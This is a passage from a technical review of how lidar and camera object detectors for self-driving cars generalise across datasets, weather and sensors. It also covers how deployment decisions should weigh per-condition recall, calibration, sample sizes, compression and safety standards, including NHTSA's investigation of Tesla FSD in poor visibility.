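Here N is the number of points in the voxel, pᵢ is the position of point i and μ is their average position. The matrix describes how far the points spread and in which directions. Moving the whole object changes every pᵢ and μ by the same amount, so the matrix stays the same. The network can still locate objects, because each voxel keeps its place in the grid.

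With standard training and the last checkpoint, this change raised Voxel R-CNN's Waymo-to-KITTI car AP from 19.3 to 78.8. Eskandar's corrected anchor had brought the same type of detector to only 59.5, even with labelled KITTI scans. The two set-ups differ in detail, but wrong car sizes were clearly not the only problem.

The original detector's boxes scored 66.7 when judged only by their outlines from above, and the new input raised this to 87.3. The gain in 3D was much larger, which suggests that many of the original boxes had roughly the right outline but the wrong height or vertical position. Datasets measure height from different origins, which researchers usually align by hand, and a detector that receives absolute coordinates depends on that alignment.

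A controlled comparison of transfer from nuScenes to KITTI supports removing the coordinates. Keeping the coordinates and adding the covariance matrix raised mean AP only from 21.1 to 22.5. Using local features alone raised it to 37.6, though performance on nuScenes itself fell by 0.6 points. In transfer from Waymo to KITTI, the simplest local feature, a point's distance from its voxel, gave most of the benefit, with a car AP of 74.6.

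The method has little effect on sparse scans. It raised car AP only from 19.1 to 20.1 when a detector trained on Waymo was tested on nuScenes. In nuScenes, 94 per cent of occupied voxels contain one or two points, and the covariance of a single point is zero. Eskandar's conclusion that no training choice works for every place therefore holds for sparse scanners, but it is too pessimistic for dense ones.

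Local features also help when the scanner's position on the vehicle changes. Malić and colleagues used them in the top-ranked entry in the sensor-placement track of the 2025 RoboSense competition (*The RoboSense Challenge*, 2026).

### Training on several datasets

Training on more varied data gives mixed results. Malić and colleagues compare their method with MDT3D, an earlier method that trains on three datasets and tests on a fourth. All scores were obtained with CenterPoint and are mean AP over cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

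| Test dataset | Best single other dataset | MDT3D, three others | GBlobs, three others | Trained on the test dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 43.0 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 28.8 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 7.2 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 13.0 | 6.4 | 23.8 | 40.2 |

When tested on Waymo, MDT3D trained on three datasets scored half as high as plain CenterPoint trained on ONCE alone. *UniFlow* (2025) suggests that datasets conflict because they define their labels differently. It found that combining datasets did help lidar models that estimate how points move, a task that needs no object classes.

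A test with consistent labels supports this explanation. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses data from a taxi and a bus in Japan, labelled by the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam scanner on its roof and smaller ones around it, while the bus has scanners at the front, rear and corners. The table gives mean AP on the bus under the nuScenes centre-distance rule, so errors in size have little effect on the score.

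| Training data | Mean AP on the bus |
| --- | --- |
| Taxi only | 53.1 |
| Taxi, then the bus with labels generated by a larger detector | 52.0 |
| Taxi, then 10% of the bus data | 61.8 |
| Bus only | 62.0 |
| Taxi and bus together | 64.5 |
| Both together, then part of the network on the bus | 65.6 |

Joint training gave better results on the bus than training on bus data alone, and it also raised the taxi's score from 58.6 to 63.3. Training with a tenth of the labelled bus data recovered almost all of the lost performance. Adaptation without human labels failed. Tanaka and colleagues also cite the MDT3D scores as evidence that joint training lowers performance, but according to Malić and colleagues, those scores come from detectors that were never trained on the test dataset.

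Richer labels are not a general solution either. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) trains segmentation models to predict a fuller version of the scene, built from accumulated points, from a single scan. The effect depended strongly on the pair of datasets.

### Rain

Darkness is not a major problem for lidar. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021), detection from lidar alone scored 56.7 mean AP by day and 60.1 at night. Rain, snow and fog do cause problems, because they add false points and weaken the laser light, which passes through them twice. If they weaken it at a rate α per metre, an object at distance R returns exp(−2αR) of the signal it would return in clear air. At α = 0.01, that is 37 per cent at 50 metres and 14 per cent at 100 metres.

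In Eskandar's rain test, PV-RCNN's vehicle AP fell from 71.2 on Waymo to 55.5 in Kirkland, and its pedestrian AP fell from 67.7 to 22.2. Augmentation barely changed the scores in the rain. Across object pasting, beam removal and object thinning, vehicle AP stayed between 55.0 and 56.1, and pedestrian AP between 21.5 and 23.9.

None of these augmentations imitates rain, so Eskandar's result doesn't rule out that weather augmentation can help. In *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) simulated how raindrops scatter and weaken laser light, and training on the simulated scans improved mean AP in real rain.

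Eskandar also found that detectors trained on clear Waymo data did as well as or better than detectors trained on rainy Kirkland data, especially for pedestrians. Eskandar concluded that rain makes objects hard to recognise whatever the training data. But Waymo has 2.2 million pedestrian labels and Kirkland has 21,000, so even the fifth of Waymo that Eskandar used has roughly 20 times as many as Kirkland. The result shows that a large clear dataset can beat a small rainy one, but equal amounts of data might give the opposite result.

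### Snow and fog

Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, trained PV-RCNN on equal amounts of data, 4,000 scans at a time, and tested it on CADC, a Canadian dataset recorded in snow.

| Training scans | Car | Pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear KITTI | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| KITTI with simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| Half clear KITTI, half CADC | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| Half simulated snow, half CADC | 39.5 | 34.9 |
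| CADC | 47.9 | 41.6 |

Training on real snowy scans worked far better here than training on clear ones, unlike in the rain test. But CADC also differs from KITTI in its scanner and streets, so training on CADC removes those differences too. The first two rows are a fairer test of simulated snow because the streets stay the same. In that comparison, simulated snow added 21.6 points for cars. Some of that gain may be adaptation rather than generalisation, because the simulator's final step learns realistic signal strengths from scans of the target conditions.

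In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that AP for cars rose as snowfall increased, both in CADC and in WADS-3D, a dataset from northern Michigan with very heavy snow. They tested five detectors and grouped the scans by the number of points that came from falling snow.

Cars in heavier snow returned more laser points, which made them easier to detect. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car scatters light back to the scanner, whereas clean paint reflects much of it away like a mirror. Falling snow still harmed detection in WADS-3D, since deleting the snow points raised AP by 6.7 on average. In CADC, deleting them made almost no difference. The study covers only cars, and heavier snow may not make pedestrians easier to detect.

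Eskandar found detectors without anchors more robust in rain, but only for pedestrians. For vehicles, PV-RCNN scored 54.3 with anchors and 52.8 without them, so on cars the study roughly agrees with Yang and Bos, who found detectors with anchors more robust in snow.

Better tests need snowy and clear scans that are otherwise alike. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) provides such data for CADC, with 74 pairs of snowy and clear sequences recorded in the same season, on similar roads and with the same vehicle platform.

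Many fog tests still rely on simulation. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a version of KITTI with artificial rain, fog and strong sunlight, plus only 442 real fog samples. Since training can't restore points that the scanner never received, *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) argues for adding radar, whose longer waves pass through bad weather more easily.

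### Weight decay and dropout

None of these studies varies weight decay or ordinary dropout, so the published decay values for lidar detectors remain untested under changed conditions. The formula for box size is one reason to expect little from decay. Decay shrinks the weights that produce t, which pulls t towards zero and each box towards the size of its anchor. That helps in a new country only if the anchor fits the cars there.

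The closest test of dropout comes from lidar segmentation. *3DLabelProp* (2025) examines reflectivity, the strength of each returned signal, which varies between scanners and is the input most likely to mislead a model. Leaving it out improved results on a new dataset for every model tested but lowered them on the training dataset. The researchers also applied the idea behind sensor-stream dropout by hiding reflectivity in half of the training scans. The resulting model did much better on the training dataset than one trained without reflectivity, and about as well in most of the new conditions.

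*Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop* (2025) hides whole regions of points during training to prepare segmentation models for the gaps bad weather leaves. The models reached 39.2 mIoU in bad weather with the best settings, and 22.1 when trained on synthetic data.

### Finding the fault before choosing a remedy

In Eskandar's error counts, sparser scans mainly led to missed objects, while new places led to many false boxes, most of which disappeared once the anchor fitted. A few hundred labelled scans from the new vehicle or country are probably enough to tell these causes apart in the same way, as long as the team keeps them out of the final test.

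1. Score the boxes both from above and in 3D. If the score from above is much higher, check the scanner's mounting height and the origin of the coordinates first.
2. Compare predicted and true sizes for the objects that the detector finds. If the boxes are too large or too small by a constant factor, change the anchor. For a dense scanner, also train a version with local features.
3. Sort the missed objects by their number of points. If most have only a few, retrain with beam removal that follows the beam angles of the new scanner, and try taller voxels.
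4. In bad weather, compare snowy or rainy scans with clear ones for objects at similar distances and with similar numbers of points. If detection is worse even then, try simulated weather. If the objects return hardly any points, the vehicle needs another sensor.

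## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Most of the studies so far rank models by a mean score. This is reasonable for comparing training methods but a poor basis for releasing a model, because the mean can rise while the model misses more pedestrians in fog.

### What the mean leaves out

Suppose a team tests its current model and a candidate on the same 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them in fog.

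| Condition | Pedestrians | Current model finds | Candidate finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 9,500 | 8,075 (85%) | 8,265 (87%) |
| Fog | 500 | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 8,425 (84.3%) | 8,565 (85.7%) |

The candidate's overall recall is 1.4 points higher, but it misses 200 people in fog where the current model misses 150.

Averaging over classes can hide the same kind of loss. In *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018), a detector trained on Cityscapes averaged 18.8 AP over eight classes in synthetic fog, but AP for individual classes ranged from 9.1 to 27.1. The average would rise if AP increased by 9 points for trains and fell by 8 points for people, if the other classes stayed the same.

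To decide whether to release a model, the team needs its recall for each class, split by condition and distance. They should measure recall at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use, since AP summarises all thresholds. They also need the rate of false alarms at that threshold, because a lower threshold lets the model detect more people but makes the car brake unnecessarily more often.

Stopping distance shows which distances matter most. A car at speed v that takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a needs

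d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, a vehicle needs 28 metres to stop on a dry road (braking at 7 m/s²) and 38 metres on a slippery one (4 m/s²). If the model first detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead on the slippery road, the vehicle cannot stop in time.

Recall per frame is also ambiguous. A recall of 90 per cent could mean that the model misses each person in one frame out of ten, which tracking software can usually compensate for, or that it never detects one person in ten. The team should also report the share of people the model detects before the car is within stopping distance of them.

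The report should show the result for the worst condition next to the mean. Conditions with few pedestrians often rank worst by chance, so each result should include the number of pedestrians and a confidence interval.

### Calibration under shift

The car's path-planning software may treat a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.9 differently from one detected with 0.4. If detections with the same confidence are correct more or less often in fog than in clear weather, a threshold tuned on clear days will be wrong in fog.

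*Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) measured calibration on driving images. It sorted a detector's predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A detector trained on simulated streets was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes was much better calibrated. The simulated and real images differ in both streets and rendering, so the test can't show which difference worsened calibration.

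*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) examined how to test calibration, using two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on everyday photos with and without distribution shift. The detectors often looked well calibrated when judged only by the highest class probability for each box, but the other probabilities were unreliable. This matters when a box gets 0.55 for background and 0.45 for pedestrian, because the pedestrian probability is the only sign of a person.

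They also recommend assessing each class separately. Suppose a detector returns 900 cars and 100 pedestrians, all with a confidence of 0.90, and is right about 828 of the cars and 72 of the pedestrians. Overall accuracy is 90 per cent, so the pooled calibration error is zero, yet the detector is overconfident about pedestrians by 18 percentage points.

Calibration can also depend on a box's position and size. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) uses a calibration measure that accounts for both. A team could more simply report pedestrian calibration by distance. Huseljic and colleagues examine detectors before and after the steps that remove duplicate boxes. For a release, the figures after those steps matter most, because the planner receives the boxes that remain.

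Good calibration doesn't make up for low recall, and a model that uses test-time dropout still needs to be tested for both. BRAVO's reliability measures cover segmentation, not bounding boxes.

### How many pedestrians a test needs

Suppose the current model finds 80 per cent of pedestrians in fog and the candidate is expected to find 82. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. If each model is tested on its own sample of independent pedestrians, the number per model is

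n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.82, this gives about 6,000.

Video frames of the same person don't give independent results, so the test needs more labelled boxes. If each person appears in m frames and the results for one person have a correlation of ρ, the team must multiply the number of boxes needed for independent results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the test needs about 63,000 labelled boxes showing about 3,200 people. People on the same drive also share the same fog, which can increase the number of boxes needed further.

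Testing both models on the same pedestrians usually reduces the number of pedestrians needed. Only pedestrians detected by exactly one model provide information about the difference between the models. If these make up 10 per cent of the total, about 2,000 independent pedestrians are enough. If the two models' misses were unrelated, the models would disagree on 31 per cent of pedestrians, and testing them on the same pedestrians would not reduce the number needed.

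Public bad-weather test sets are small by this standard. The night set that Mahin and colleagues built from ACDC contains 829 people. If recall starts at 80 per cent, the smallest change that an unpaired test of that size can reliably detect is 5 to 6 points. A paired test can detect a change of about 3 points if the two results differ for 10 per cent of the people.

For detector calibration, *Cal-DETR* (2023) uses 500 Cityscapes images with simulated fog. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) uses 500 clear images and the same 500 with added fog. At the Cityscapes training set's average of 7.0 people per image, 500 images would contain about 3,500 people. That is enough for the paired test if the people are independent, but not for the unpaired test. The fog in both papers is also artificial.

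Two models may still differ even if a test finds no significant difference between them. If both really detect 80 per cent of pedestrians, showing that the candidate is at most 2 percentage points worse takes about 6,300 independent pedestrians per model. Showing that a single system has a very low miss rate also takes a large sample. For 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than one person in 1,000, a team must test it on about 3,000 people, and it must miss none.

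Splitting the results by condition and distance multiplies the amount of data needed. Four conditions and three distance bands make 12 groups, so 2,000 pedestrians per group means 24,000 in total. The team should decide beforehand which groups' results can block a release, and collect enough data for those groups first.

### Testing the model that will run in the car

The network in the vehicle is often a compressed version of the one the researchers tested. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or whole channels.

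Quantisation can do more harm in fog than on clear days. Suppose an 8-bit format divides the range from 0 to 10 into 255 steps of 0.039. Rounding changes a feature with a value of 5 on a clear day by at most 0.02, or 0.4 per cent. If fog weakens that feature to 0.05, rounding lowers it by about a fifth, to 0.039. Engineers often set the range from a small sample of images, so that sample should include bad weather.

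Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested pruning on general images in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Moderate pruning changed overall accuracy little, but accuracy fell much more on a small share of the images than on the rest, and the pruned networks were more sensitive to corruptions such as noise. However, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues found in *A Winning Hand* (2021) that some ways of pruning improved accuracy on corrupted images. Neither study used driving data, and their results differ, so a team can't infer a compressed model's performance in fog from the original model's.

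Retraining requires the same caution even if the training procedure is unchanged, because a new random seed alone can shift scores on real streets, as Termöhlen and colleagues found.

A repeat test after compression can need fairly little data because the original and compressed models usually agree. If they disagree on only 4 per cent of pedestrians, about 780 independent pedestrians are enough to detect a 2-percentage-point change. The team should run the test on the vehicle's chip, with the final thresholds.

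### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when glare hides a person from a camera that is working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough.

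The newest rules for fully autonomous vehicles come from the UN forum for vehicle regulations, which adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version is a Global Technical Regulation, on which the American road-safety regulator NHTSA invited comments in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement.

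Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, and the earliest it can be is the end of January 2027. The official notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The estimate of about a month in UN News (2026) was therefore too short.

| Text | Training choices | Data coverage | Residual risk |
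| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 | No set method | Conditions that can trigger a hazard, and a search for unknown ones | Must meet acceptance criteria the manufacturer has justified |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Justified measures for developing the AI component | Requirements for datasets from design to maintenance | A safety argument for the AI component |
| UL 4600 | Justified in the safety case | Suitable training and test data, and robustness to variation | No fixed pass mark; the safety case must justify it |
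| UN rules | No set method | Simulation, track and road tests | No unreasonable risk; at least as good as a competent human driver |

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation also requires a safety management system, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. China also has a mandatory standard, which takes effect in July 2027 and includes confirmatory tests by third parties, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

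None of the four texts in the table prescribes a weight decay, dropout rate or any other regulariser, and none mentions regularisation in its stated scope. Anyone citing a clause on training should check the full text of the current edition. In practice, the team must use test results to justify its choice of regulariser in the safety argument.

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, consider ISO 21448 inadequate for the probabilistic behaviour of AI. ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this, but neither ISO document gives a recall threshold for deciding whether to release a model.

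### When performance is still too low

A team can narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, by excluding fog or lowering the vehicle's maximum speed in it. Suppose pedestrian recall in fog is acceptable only up to 30 metres. With one second to react and braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle can stop within that distance from at most 12 m/s, or 43 km/h, so that is its speed limit in fog.

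Such a limit works only if the vehicle can detect the fog. Chen and Wang tested a monitor for unfamiliar input in a driving simulator. It compares the features in a detector's hidden layers with those of the training images and raises an alarm when the distance between them is too large. The detector tended to perform worse as the distance grew, and unrelated images, such as animal photos, were noticeably farther from the training images. Chen and Wang also tested noise and mosaic patterns, but did no road tests.

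False alarms are a problem for any such monitor because bad conditions are rare. If fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of foggy frames and 2 per cent of clear ones, about 69 per cent of its alarms are false. Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

Instance normalisation and style mixing make the network's features for foggy and clear images more similar. This can help recognition, but it may also prevent a monitor that uses the same features from detecting fog. A separate fog detector avoids this problem. A monitor based on the network's features needs a new threshold and a new test every time the network is retrained.

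Adding radar or lidar helps where the camera image no longer shows the object, provided the team also tests the combined system with each sensor missing. More data is the better remedy if people can still recognise the objects in the images. If the test set is too small to show whether the other remedies work, the first new recordings should go into it.

### An investigation into reduced visibility

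NHTSA is investigating what Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it. FSD allegedly fails to recognise poor visibility and to warn the driver properly.

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), dated 18 March, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. In its own review, Tesla concluded that an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labels, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

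In July, the regulator sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility, the regulator asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct and wrong decisions, and the thresholds. It also asked whether public statements, such as Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", match the system's capabilities.

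Tesla's answers to NHTSA's information request were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. An October timeline in Digital Trends puts the number of vehicles covered by the investigation at about 3.2 million and lists no recall from it. NHTSA has not attributed the crashes to any regulariser or other training choice.

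### What a reviewer should ask to see

1. The operational design domain, with limits the vehicle can measure, such as visibility in metres, and what the vehicle does when it reaches them.
2. The number of training, validation and test examples for each place, type of weather, time of day and sensor, and what is known about the pretraining data.
3. Every regulariser and its setting, with the alternatives the team tried and the images it used to choose.
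4. Evidence that the final test shares no drives or streets with training or tuning, and a record of how often anyone has scored a model on it.
5. Pedestrian recall and false alarms by distance and condition, at the vehicle's own threshold, with the number of different people in each group and a confidence interval.
6. A paired comparison with the current release, including video of people whom only the current release finds.
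7. Calibration for pedestrians in each condition, measured on the boxes that reach the planner.
8. The same results for the exact compressed model on the vehicle's hardware, and the spread between seeds if the team plans to retrain.
9. Tests with each sensor blocked or missing. For the visibility monitor, the share of bad conditions it catches, its false alarms and the seconds of warning it gives.
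10. A list of known failures that remain, with the reason for accepting each one and the name of the person who accepted it.
11. The plan for monitoring after release, including how the team will find crashes in its logs and which results would make it restrict or withdraw the system.
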